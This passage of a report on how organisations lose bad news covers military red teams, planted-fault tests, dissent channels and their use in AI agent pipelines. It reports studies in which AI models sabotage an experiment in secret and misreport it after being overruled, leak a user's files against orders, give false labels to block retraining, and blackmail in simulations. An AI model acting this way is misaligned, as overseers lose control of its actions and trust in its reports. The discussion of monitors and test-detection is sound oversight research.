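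The team then needs roughly the same access as the threat it imitates. A team playing a thief shouldn't get the keys, but one looking for the worst hidden fault in a fleet should see every maintenance record. The team logs each step of its attempt so that others can later tell a real weakness from bad luck. Its report gives the test conditions as well as the result, and goes to someone above the owner of the plan.

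The last step is to require a response to the findings, and the Pentagon has struggled with it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) followed up on weaknesses that cyber red teams had found. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024), no organization was responsible for making sure that anyone dealt with them. The Inspector General's office told one command to rank the risk of each open weakness, reduce the high risks at once, and put whatever it couldn't fix immediately on an approved plan with milestones. The 2024 instruction was meant to close such gaps, but a federal oversight site still lists four of the audit's recommendations as open.

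Independent teams are also expensive to maintain. In 2016, US Joint Chiefs of Staff guidance recommended that independent experts critique operations during planning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. But the US Army's red-team school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, War on the Rocks reports. The British handbook now focuses on a "red team mindset", a set of quick checks that staff apply to their own work, because a formal team takes time to assemble and often costs too much. Staff who check their own plans will catch some mistakes, but their checks are not independent and usually produce no test result.

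### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game that Congress had required. US Joint Forces Command ran the game, which was set in 2007, to test its own concepts for new ways of fighting. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the events from interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the American side. A red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a regional power resembling Iraq or Iran. A control group ruled on the outcome of each action. Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had personally chosen Van Riper and said beforehand that the red team could win.

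Blue began with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper decided an invasion was coming and struck first, once the American carrier group was within range. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier because Blue could intercept his phone and radio traffic. His forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in about ten minutes.

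Van Riper described the aftermath in a secret report dated August 12, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which is now in the National Security Archive. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, it based the losses on how many ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had judged the losses much heavier. When it emerged that the software had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer removed every hit by those missiles, which saved only one ship.

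The control group then restricted the red team more and more, as Van Riper's report and Zenko describe.

| What the red team wanted to do | What the control group decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at night | Red could not start a fight at night, though Blue's ground forces could | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| Protect its air defenses | Red had to expose them to attack, and could not fire on the airborne landing | Real troops had to land on schedule |
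| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded | Refused | Out of character for the commander; later, the required response was too secret for the exercise |
| Hold four disputed islands | Red's troops on two of them had to surrender | Blue could not muster enough force to take all four |

From July 29, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. When Blue's sensors could not find the red commander, the control group scripted his position every day until a planned raid killed him.

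Kernan defended the game in a Pentagon briefing on September 17, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment to examine concepts and that Van Riper had judged it as an exercise. About 13,500 service members took part, many of them in live maneuvers, and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, the troops would have waited for nerve gas to clear or landed elsewhere, but there was no time for either in the game.

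Kernan also argued that the fleet had started from an unfair position. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software placed the simulated fleet in the same positions, within sight of the enemy. The navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' self-defense systems because they had begun firing on commercial traffic. Kernan regretted using the words "free play", but denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

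Much of this defense is reasonable. The unfair starting position makes 19 ships a poor estimate of what such an attack would do to a real fleet. Refloating the ships was also sensible because thousands of troops were waiting, as Zenko later told Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Van Riper was a partisan witness who already distrusted the concepts and saw only one side of the game. In his report, he criticized Blue for using almost no propaganda, but the control staff told him afterward that Blue had produced plenty and none of it had reached him.

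Time pressure justifies restarting the exercise to make use of the troops, but it doesn't make the result evidence that the concepts work. Joint Forces Command's own final report contradicts Kernan on the main point. In a passage that Zenko quotes, it says that limits on the red team grew until "the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. The same report opens with the command calling the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". According to Jones, it describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

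Bad news can therefore get lost even after a red team has produced it. Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to the command's leaders and got no reply, and the public could not read it until 2024, after a declassification request that took eleven years. Bell did not need the report because he had watched his fleet sink. He became an advocate of red teams and estimates that he later had at least 20 set up.

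Joint Forces Command owned the concepts, chose the red commander, appointed the referees and wrote the report, so it could soften the result at every stage. A better arrangement would give someone outside the command the power to change the rules once play had begun. That person would record each change and the reason for it, and keep the first result separate from anything that happened after a restart.

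### Planting faults in a reporting chain

A red team can attack the reporting chain as well as the plan. Someone outside the chain creates a fault at the bottom, for example by putting a dead battery in a truck, and writes it on a sealed list. The usual reports go up, and the tester checks whether the fault appears in the one the general reads. The survival rate is the share of planted faults that arrive:

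*S* = *r* / *n*,

where *n* is the number planted and *r* the number reported at the top. If the general's report mentions 12 of 20 planted faults, *S* is 60%.

Twenty faults make a small sample. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

(*r* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(*r*(*n* − *r*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84),

or 39% to 78% in this case. The general knows that the chain loses a good deal, but not whether it loses a quarter of the faults or more than half. With 120 of 200 faults reported, the interval would shrink to between 53% and 67%.

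The rate can also be used to estimate the total number of real faults, including those that never arrived. If the same report lists 30 real faults and the chain passes on 60%, there were probably about 50. The confidence interval for that total runs from 38 to 78, and the estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to report as planted ones.

A tester who can read the intermediate reports can also see where faults disappear. Suppose 18 of the 20 faults appear in the workshop's log, 15 in the chief's report, 13 in the battalion's and 12 in the general's. The chief lost three and the battalion two, a difference too small to blame anyone for. But if the log had listed all 20 and the chief's report only 12, the general would know to look at what happened between those two documents.

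A chain that reported every truck as broken would have a perfect survival rate, so the tester also needs to include trucks known to be sound. If the chain reports five of 20 sound trucks as faulty, its warnings are less reliable than the 60% survival rate suggests.

### RI-Bench

Planted tests are cheap to run on AI agents. Guo and colleagues used broken tools and missing files to test agents at the bottom of a chain. Xie, Zhang and colleagues then tested the layer above in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), where a senior agent turns material from people or other agents into a decision or a report. The senior agents' work on their benchmark, RI-Bench (for "role integrity"), cost about 24 cents per run over 12,392 runs on eight models.

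The researchers wrote the subordinates' material in advance, so they could change one part of it and keep the case the same. They used real cases from three institutions whose rules require the senior person to weigh, verify or relay that material. Each model worked under two prompts. One gave only the role and the task, and the other also listed the role's duties.

| Duty | What counted as failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average | Average when told its duties |
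|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh | Following three vague reviews against one specific review | 20% (Claude Opus 5) | 71% (GLM-5.3) | 48% | 28% |
| Verify | Stating a planted error as fact | under 1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 7% (GLM-5.3-Flash) | about 3% | about 3% |
| Relay | Citing a claim without either of its limitations | 20% (Claude Opus 5) | 65% (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 47% | 33% |

In the weighing test, agents played the chairs who decide whether a machine learning conference accepts a paper. They judged 118 real papers, with the authors' replies to reviewers. For each paper, a model had written three vague reviews that argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review that argued for it. One agent recommended a decision, then a second read all the material again and made the final choice.

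Following the majority is not always a mistake, since the conference's decision could have been wrong. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with that decision 31% of the time, so the majority accounts for about 17 points of the 48%. The effect was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores hardly changed the result. In a smaller test with four models, the agents followed two vague reviews against one 28% of the time, three against one 53%, and four against one 62%.

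The second agent added almost no protection. Its decision matched the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 runs. When its prompt told it to overrule recommendations based only on vote counts, it still agreed in 891 of 939 runs. Sending the orchestrator's summary to another agent for approval may therefore add very little protection, even when the second agent can read all the original material.

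In the verification test, agents ruled on 120 US Supreme Court cases in which one side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided. The correct record was in the same folder. A scoring model marked only 2.9% of rulings as repeating the error. That figure may be too high, because human readers confirmed just five of the 15 marked rulings in their sample. The agents might also have remembered the cases instead of checking the record.

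Most rulings silently left out the error. Only 9% openly corrected the lawyer, though this rose to 25% when the prompt listed the judge's duties. A general would also want to know about such a misstatement, since a subordinate who gets one checkable fact wrong may have got others wrong.

The relay test is closest to the usual way bad news gets softened. Agents wrote reports for 120 British parliamentary inquiries. In each one, two witnesses made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. A report passed if it kept either limitation, and omitted claims didn't count towards the score. Even by this lenient standard, 47% of the cited claims lost both limitations. Counting omissions, only about a quarter of the planted claims reached the reader with either limitation. A committee chair has to leave out a lot, so some of those omissions were probably right.

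This figure is better for comparing models than as an exact rate. Three people labeled a sample of the reports, and their individual estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%, although their majority verdict matched the scoring model's 47%.

In a typical run, the agent opened every file it had, so the limitations disappeared mostly in the writing. A log showing that an orchestrator opened a subagent's report is therefore weak evidence of what it passed on. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents reported 37.5% of broken tools. If an orchestrator kept 53% of those warnings, as the average model did with the witnesses' limitations, a person would hear about roughly 20% of the broken tools. Nobody has measured both losses in one pipeline, so this is only a rough guess.

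Telling the agents their duties helped unevenly. On relaying, Claude Opus 5 stayed at 20% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at about 60%, while most of the others improved. Some of the gain came from agents citing different claims. Among claims they cited under both prompts, the loss fell from 46% to 33%, but 51 claims lost limitations they had kept under the shorter prompt. In the control version of the weighing test, where the majority was specific and supported the actual decision, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%, so an orchestrator told to think independently will sometimes overrule subagents who are right.

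General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model performed the three duties. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an outside capability index but last on Xie and colleagues' average across the duties, though Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both. A builder therefore has to test the model that will do the job, preferably in the software that will run it, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when told its duties, did noticeably better in one agent program than in another.

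The senior agents could not question anyone, unlike a battalion commander, who can phone the workshop. The benchmark also had no version without a hierarchy, so it can't show whether the agents failed because they were in charge or because they had long documents to summarize.

### When a planted test misleads

People behave better when they think someone is testing them. This helps when everyone knows that some faults are planted but not which ones, as it did with the agricultural officers in Telangana who expected phone calls. But if the workshop chief can recognize the inspector's dead battery by its new label, the chief will report that battery, and the survival rate won't show whether other dead batteries get reported. An agent could likewise notice a folder called "test" or a suspiciously tidy error. To check for this, a builder can give a separate agent a mix of planted and real cases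 and ask it to pick out the planted ones. If it does better than chance, the planted cases need to look more like the real ones.

Planted faults can also be too easy to report. If an inspector disables a battery, the chief isn't to blame and loses nothing by reporting it. A truck that broke down because the chief skipped its service is embarrassing, and a reporting chain is most likely to lose faults of that kind. RI-Bench shows a similar gap between kinds of information. A tester who planted only procedural errors would have concluded that senior agents are almost perfectly reliable, even though nearly half of the limitations disappeared. A useful set for the truck pipeline would include an unreadable file, an outdated count, a mechanic's doubt and something that makes the orchestrator's own plan look bad.

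Each plant is also a false report, and somebody might act on it. If the general cancels a convoy because of 20 dead batteries that an inspector installed, the test has done more harm than the filtering. The tester therefore has to remove the plants after the last layer reports and before the general decides. With agents, it is safer to rerun last month's files with one fault added, although an agent may notice the old dates.

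The general should then make one person responsible for the result, someone who can change any part of the chain. A survival rate of 60% is the combined result of all the layers, so the workshop, the battalion and the headquarters can each blame the others, and in a pipeline the team that wrote the orchestrator's prompt can blame the model. The general should also set a date for the repair and have the tester plant a fresh set of faults afterward. The new test should include trucks without faults, because an instruction that makes agents report more faults may also make them report faults that aren't there.

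## Protected dissent channels

A dissent channel helps someone who has bad news and can't get it past the people above them. Suppose a maintenance officer has told the workshop chief and the battalion that the count of 131 ready trucks is too high, and they have reported it anyway. She could write to the general by a skip-level route, but the general could ignore the letter and the chief might punish her for it. A dissent channel adds a duty to answer and a ban on reprisal.

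### What the rules have to settle

Whoever designs such a channel must decide who may use it, who must read the messages, how soon someone must reply, what protects the sender, and whether the organization has to settle the disagreement or only take note of it. In 2020, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reviewed the channels at six US federal agencies. Its report, *Stifling Dissent*, distinguishes reporting channels, which make sure that leaders hear a dissenting view, from resolution channels, which investigate the view and reach a conclusion.

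The State Department has the oldest of these channels, and it only reports dissent. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's manual, sets out the rules.

- Any US citizen on the staff of the department or certain related agencies may write about foreign policy. Contractors, retirees and foreign citizens may not.
- No supervisor has to approve a message. An ambassador who receives one must send it on promptly, even if the ambassador disagrees with it.
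- The Policy Planning Staff, which manages the channel, immediately gives copies to the secretary of state and four other officials.
- It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.
- Anyone who retaliates against a sender, or reveals who the sender is, faces discipline. Performance reviews may not hold a message against its author.

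These rules exclude many of the people who see problems first. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) counted 50,400 locally employed staff, twice the department's 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees. Many local staff are foreign citizens and can't use the channel. An army with similar rules might hear from its officers but not its mechanics. A reply can also take 12 weeks, which may be soon enough for a dispute over foreign policy but too late for one over a convoy leaving that week.

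The department also reserves the channel for views that can't get through in ordinary ways. This limits the number of messages, but it makes each one an implied complaint about the sender's superiors. POGO reports that some colleagues see a message as grandstanding, or as a sign that the sender failed to persuade people in the normal way. Joseph Cassidy, a retired diplomat, told POGO that he had advised a colleague against using the channel unless this was "the issue of her career".

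### The Dissent Channel since 1971

The channel grew out of the Vietnam War. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter in 1970 against the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Richard Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave its officers a formal right to submit dissenting statements. The first procedure followed in November but did not require anyone to act on a message. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected, and in April 1972 the department officially created the channel and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge.

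The department's leaders also wanted to stop leaks. William Macomber, a senior official at the time, called the right to dissent very important but added that "we want to keep it in the house". The New York Times suggested in November 1971 that this was the channel's real purpose, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the channel as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence policy.

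In April 1971, before any procedure for dissent existed, Archer Blood, who headed the US consulate in Dhaka, sent a telegram in which members of his staff urged Washington to act against mass killings by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon was friendly with Pakistan's president and did not change US policy. The Congressional Research Service says his administration then pressed the secretary of state to reassign Blood to Washington.

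Diplomats have never used the channel much. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The record was 33 in 1977, and POGO attributes part of the surge in those years to one person. With 25,000 eligible employees, nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people. Former officials gave POGO opposite explanations for the low numbers, and the count alone can't show which is right. Some blamed fear and futility, while others thought that people could disagree comfortably in less formal ways.

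The messages' influence is also hard to judge. Berndt and Holzer believe the messages often prompt reviews and policy adjustments, and that some shape leaders' thinking years later. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it well but are not neutral. The recent messages they rely on are still classified. The Congressional Research Service looked at the few public ones and concluded that they may rarely affect policy. Its one exception was a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to prompt the Dayton peace accords three years later.

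The public cases probably understate the channel's influence. People tend to leak messages about a president's most prominent policies, which are the hardest to change. POGO describes a less dramatic success from 2013, when the diplomat David Holmes wrote that overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hindering US diplomacy. According to an award citation, his message led the department's leaders to reassess their approach. Cassidy's message about Iraq was less successful. Long afterward, he heard informally that it had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

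In early 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Donald Trump's first travel ban, which covered seven mostly Muslim countries. The message leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". It does not appear to have changed the policy. With so many signatures, it was more a petition than a confidential report, and the secretary of state probably learned more from it about how strongly employees felt than about any facts the layers below had left out. Bethany Milton, its main author, told POGO that she never felt retaliation but knew one signer who she believed had suffered it.

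The department has confirmed a few cases of reprisal. In 1978, one of its boards found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia who had used the channel and retired under pressure. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not penalize the ambassador, who stayed three more years. In 1994, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose one of her decisions. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. The inspector general did not substantiate two allegations from 2014 and 2015.

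The number of cases of retaliation is unknown because the inspector general does not track which retaliation complaints involve the channel. Reprisal can also be very hard to detect. Diplomats who go too long without a promotion have to leave, so a supervisor can end a career with a lukewarm review that never mentions the dissent message.

In March 2025, ten officers from the department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, according to AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. AFSA gave them an award, and its magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2026), credits the message with prompting inquiries in Congress. Eric Burkett, one of the ten, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed, and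 a duty to reply has little value if the leader can deny receiving the message.

The written protections remain in place. A section of the State Department manual with revisions from November 2025 allows staff to use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), dated September, exempts internal dissent from the review that public statements need. But staff may not trust these promises. On a Lawfare podcast about AFSA's report on the Foreign Service in 2025, John Dinkelman warned that people who fear retaliation for candid advice will start to worry more about themselves.

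### Channels that must reach a decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, set up a channel for resolving disagreements in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor who disagrees with a final decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of at least three people reviews. Where possible, the panelists come from outside the chain of command of everyone involved, and one comes from a list the dissenter suggests. The panel and the parties agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder to answer a different question from the one the dissenter asked. After interviews and a review of documents, the panel reports to a senior manager, who must decide. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official.

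Dissenters who want to stay anonymous can work through a surrogate, who passes questions and answers between them and the panel. They can also ask the agency to publish the case file, with or without their names.

This process leads to change more often than the State Department's does. POGO found that NRC dissents often led to new or clearer policies. In 2019, for example, an employee challenged how the agency had handled a reactor fuel issue. The employee lost but appealed, and the agency clarified its policies. The subject matter helps. A panel of engineers can check a claim about fuel, and a disputed truck count is closer to that kind of claim than to a dispute over a war, which often depends on goals that no panel can settle.

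The table compares several of the channels, using POGO's figures except for the State Department's, which come from Berndt and Holzer.

| Channel | What happens to a dissent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, Dissent Channel | Senior officials read it and someone replies | Almost 9 a year, 1972–2017 |
| NRC, differing professional opinion | A panel investigates a final decision and a manager rules | Just over 3 a year, 2010–2018 |
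| NRC, non-concurrence | Managers resolve it before the decision is final | Almost 15 a year, 2010–2018 |
| NASA, Safety Reporting System | Safety officials can investigate an anonymous report | Almost 25 a year since 1987 |
| Food and Drug Administration, drug center's panel process | A panel can review it | 2 in nine years, neither of which reached a panel |

NRC staff used the non-concurrence process about five times as often as the fuller process. Non-concurrence takes less effort, and a manager may find it easier to change a draft than to reverse a decision. Most cases in the fuller process between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120.

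A duty to decide has not removed the fear of reprisal. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said it led to a worse performance rating. These groups are small, since there are only about three cases a year, and respondents were reporting what they believed had happened to them. Even so, colleagues who hear such stories may keep quiet. In a wider survey in 2015, 20% of respondents did not think they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

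NASA's Safety Reporting System relies on anonymity instead. Staff mail their reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details before safety officials see them. An investigator who accidentally works out who sent a report must leave the case. The system is used more, which is some evidence that anonymity helps, though the agencies differ in size and in the concerns they accept. Anonymity offers less protection in a small unit, where only one person may have seen the broken trucks.

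NASA has a separate process for disputed decisions, which usually puts the decision on hold while people argue about it. A manager can go ahead in the meantime only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. Appeals can go as high as the head of the agency, and at least two have.

In 2019, two members of Congress tried and failed to create a protected channel for the US military and Defense Department civilians. Existing channels also have weak legal backing. Agency policies forbid retaliation, but the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, told POGO that it was "untested" whether whistleblower law covers the use of a dissent channel. POGO wants Congress to settle this and agencies to open their channels to contractors, allow anonymous messages and publish yearly figures on use and retaliation. But a 2013 study for the NRC found that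 leaders' commitment mattered most. This is a problem because leaders who welcome disagreement have less need of a formal channel.

### How much silence a group can survive

Protection makes people more willing to speak, but a group that started out wrong recovers only if its members also listen. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* models this mathematically for teams of AI agents. Each agent has a private belief, which is right or wrong. In every round, it makes a public statement and sees what several other agents stated. If most of them agree with its belief, it states that belief.

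If most of the agents it sees disagree with it, an agent withholds its dissent with probability *c* and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own belief with probability *a*, the internalization rate. Otherwise, it speaks up and may reconsider because of the disagreement. The net correction rate, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), measures how strongly this reconsidering favors the right answer. Here *ρ* is the chance that an agent reconsiders when everyone it sees disagrees, and *r* is the chance that it then settles on the right answer.

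Suppose nearly every agent is wrong and a few are right. In each round, the number who are right changes by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The term *ca* is the share of correct agents who go along with the majority and come to believe it. The last term is the gain from dissent that agents voice. The correct minority grows only if *c* is below the threshold

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *γ* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, so five correct agents in a hundred become about six. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, so five become about four. Change is slightly slower than these factors imply because agents react to statements from the previous round, but the threshold is exact.

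A dissent channel mainly lowers *c*. In this example, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 would be enough to let the minority grow. But if *a* were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and the same reduction would not be enough. People might behave similarly if years of writing the agreed line led them to believe it, though the researchers tested only language models.

In one study, researchers ran nine models on tasks in which the team could find the right answer only by sharing private clues. To measure withheld dissent, they compared each agent's public statement with its answer to a question after telling it that nobody else would see that answer. They told some teams to answer honestly, told others to value cohesion, and gave the rest neither instruction. Agents withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less it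 gained from discussion.

The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, MuSiQue, reconsidering led agents away from the right answer more often than toward it, which puts the threshold at zero, and the relationship was unclear. The researchers also controlled withholding directly in four models. Forcing agents always to withhold nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them never to withhold raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already said in public what they said in private.

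Models that reason before they answer withheld less dissent but still did badly. They often adopted the majority's answer privately too, which lowered their threshold so far that they exceeded it under all three instructions. When the researchers turned reasoning off in the same models, the models internalized the majority's answer less and gained more from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own answers and withhold clues that pointed the team to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

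The model ranked teams fairly well but underestimated how often they recovered from a wrong start. They recovered when a hidden clue reached the shared evidence, a process the equations leave out. This may be the most useful result for a reporting chain, since one line about an unreadable file could settle a question that several rounds of stated opinions would not. The tests were also narrow, because discussions were short, all agents in a team ran on the same underlying model, and a fixed format prevented free argument.

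### Agreement without persuasion

Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test in which agents had to pool their private facts. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better, while in the withheld-dissent experiments reasoning hurt performance. Both findings may hold, because Anthropic compared different models and those experiments turned reasoning on and off in the same model. A newer model may be better at recognizing which of its facts matters but still be too ready to adopt an answer it has just read.

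An agent that gives in may not have changed its mind entirely. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked inside four models while they answered questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Each agent first answered correctly alone, then answered again after three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

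Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through a model's layers into the words the model is close to producing. They measured how often the original middle step, such as Spain, was among the top 100 candidates, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated one. They repeated the test with the agent's earlier answer hidden. The last two columns cover only agents that gave in.

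| Model | Gave in to three agents | Original step still present | Still present with earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | +85 points | +43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | +22 points | +29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | +24 points | +37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | +3 points | +25 points |

The 85-point figure rests on only about 50 cases, because Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in. A model can also work out "Spain" from the question while accepting the wrong capital, so the result does not prove that it privately believes the others are mistaken. Ni and Zou therefore describe their finding as a represented premise rather than a belief. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that four agents who give the same answer were all convinced by the evidence.

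One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when it could not. A pipeline builder could try having every subagent write down its answer before it sees the others', then keeping that answer visible to it.

### A dissent field and a guaranteed pause

The simplest dissent channel for agents is a field in each subagent's report that the orchestrator can read but not edit. The surrounding system copies this field word for word into the report the person reads. In the truck example, the third subagent could write that the current file would not open and that it had counted from last year's file. The officer would see this beside the total of 131, however the orchestrator worded its summary.

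Subagents should have to fill in the field every time. The agents Guo and colleagues tested often left failures out of their reports, so many would probably leave an optional field blank. The question should also ask for facts, such as which files the agent could not read and what it used instead. In the withheld-dissent experiments, agents spoke up most on the benchmark where each private clue ruled out an option, and least where the clues were weak.

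Even without reprisals, an orchestrator can suppress dissent by discarding a subagent's report or rerunning the task until a subagent raises no objection. The system should therefore store the field from every run, including runs the orchestrator abandons.

Someone also needs time to read the objections. If 5% of three hundred subagents object and each note takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 75 minutes. If every subagent adds a standard warning about data quality, checking takes 25 hours. The orchestrator should not be able to close an objection to its own summary. As at the NRC, someone outside the dispute should decide. For a truck count, this could be an agent running on a different model that recounts the trucks at the depot.

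An agent that objects to an irreversible action, such as sending out the convoy orders, should be able to put it on hold, just as a monitor should. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, found that an escalation channel with a guaranteed pause and independent review cut the rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario from 38.73% to 1.21%.

The system has to enforce the pause, because an orchestrator could otherwise continue in order to finish its task. NASA's rule for managers would also work here. The officer could overrule the objection and send the convoy, but the record would show who accepted the risk.

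### Objecting inside the system and going outside it

An authorized channel leads to recipients that the developer or operator has chosen. An agent that picks its own recipients may be right about the facts, but nobody has agreed that it should send them private information. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company. The founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to understate to investors how much money was left.

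In some runs the agent helped the founder hide the payment. In another, it sent the misleading notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. It later told the investors not to rely on the notice, although the founder had ordered it to stop. Lynch and colleagues object that such a leak is irreversible and could do serious harm if the agent has misjudged the user. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, models should refuse illegal requests but not act as enforcers or whistleblowers. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise raise concerns or decline.

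US law also protects federal employees who take certain concerns to Congress, but they can still be investigated for doing so. In 2012, Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the danger that a dam failure posed to a reactor. At his superiors' request, the agency's inspector general investigated him and referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The prosecutor declined to bring a case.

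Lynch and colleagues also simulated an AI lab in which a project lead had overruled an agent's two objections to an experiment and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the agent, interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it swapped in a file that made the experiment do nothing and reported that everything had gone normally. They didn't test a version in which somebody independent reviewed the objections, so the results can't show whether a better channel would have prevented the interference. The model also said in 12 of the runs that it might be in a test.

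In a different experiment, Lynch and colleagues did compare agents with and without a formal way to object. They had Claude models label whether another model had followed its instructions, when it had refused them on ethical grounds. They told the Claude models that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train such refusals away. Many of the models therefore gave the false label "compliant". The researchers then added an option to decline.

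| Model giving the label | False labels without the option | False labels with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |

Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary work. An open refusal is much better than a false answer, because the person in charge knows that something is missing. But with the option available, none of the Claude models gave the correct label, so someone else would still have had to label the cases.

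## Direct access to raw data and logs

A dissent channel carries bad news only if somebody decides to object, but a leader who can see the underlying data doesn't have to wait for an objection. If a device in each truck records every attempt to start the engine, the general can look up how many trucks started this morning, regardless of what the workshop chief reported.

A record is raw, as the term is used here, if it existed before anyone with a stake in it could edit it. It may already have been processed. For example, a log is still raw if a device converted a voltage into "started" or "failed", because the device has no stake in the result. A mechanic's handwritten note isn't raw, because the mechanic may leave out a service they skipped. Even with raw data, things can go wrong at four steps.

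| Step | What it involves | How it could fail with the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Making the record | The chief parks broken trucks where the device has no signal |
| Custody | Storing the record and controlling who can change it | The chief's clerk can "correct" entries |
| Access | Letting the leader see it | The general has to ask the chief for the password |
| Interpretation | Working out what it means | The general takes 40 failed starts for 40 broken trucks, when one truck failed 40 times |

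A new password won't help if a truck is parked out of range, so it makes sense to find out which step failed before trying to fix it.

### Automated air monitors in Chinese cities

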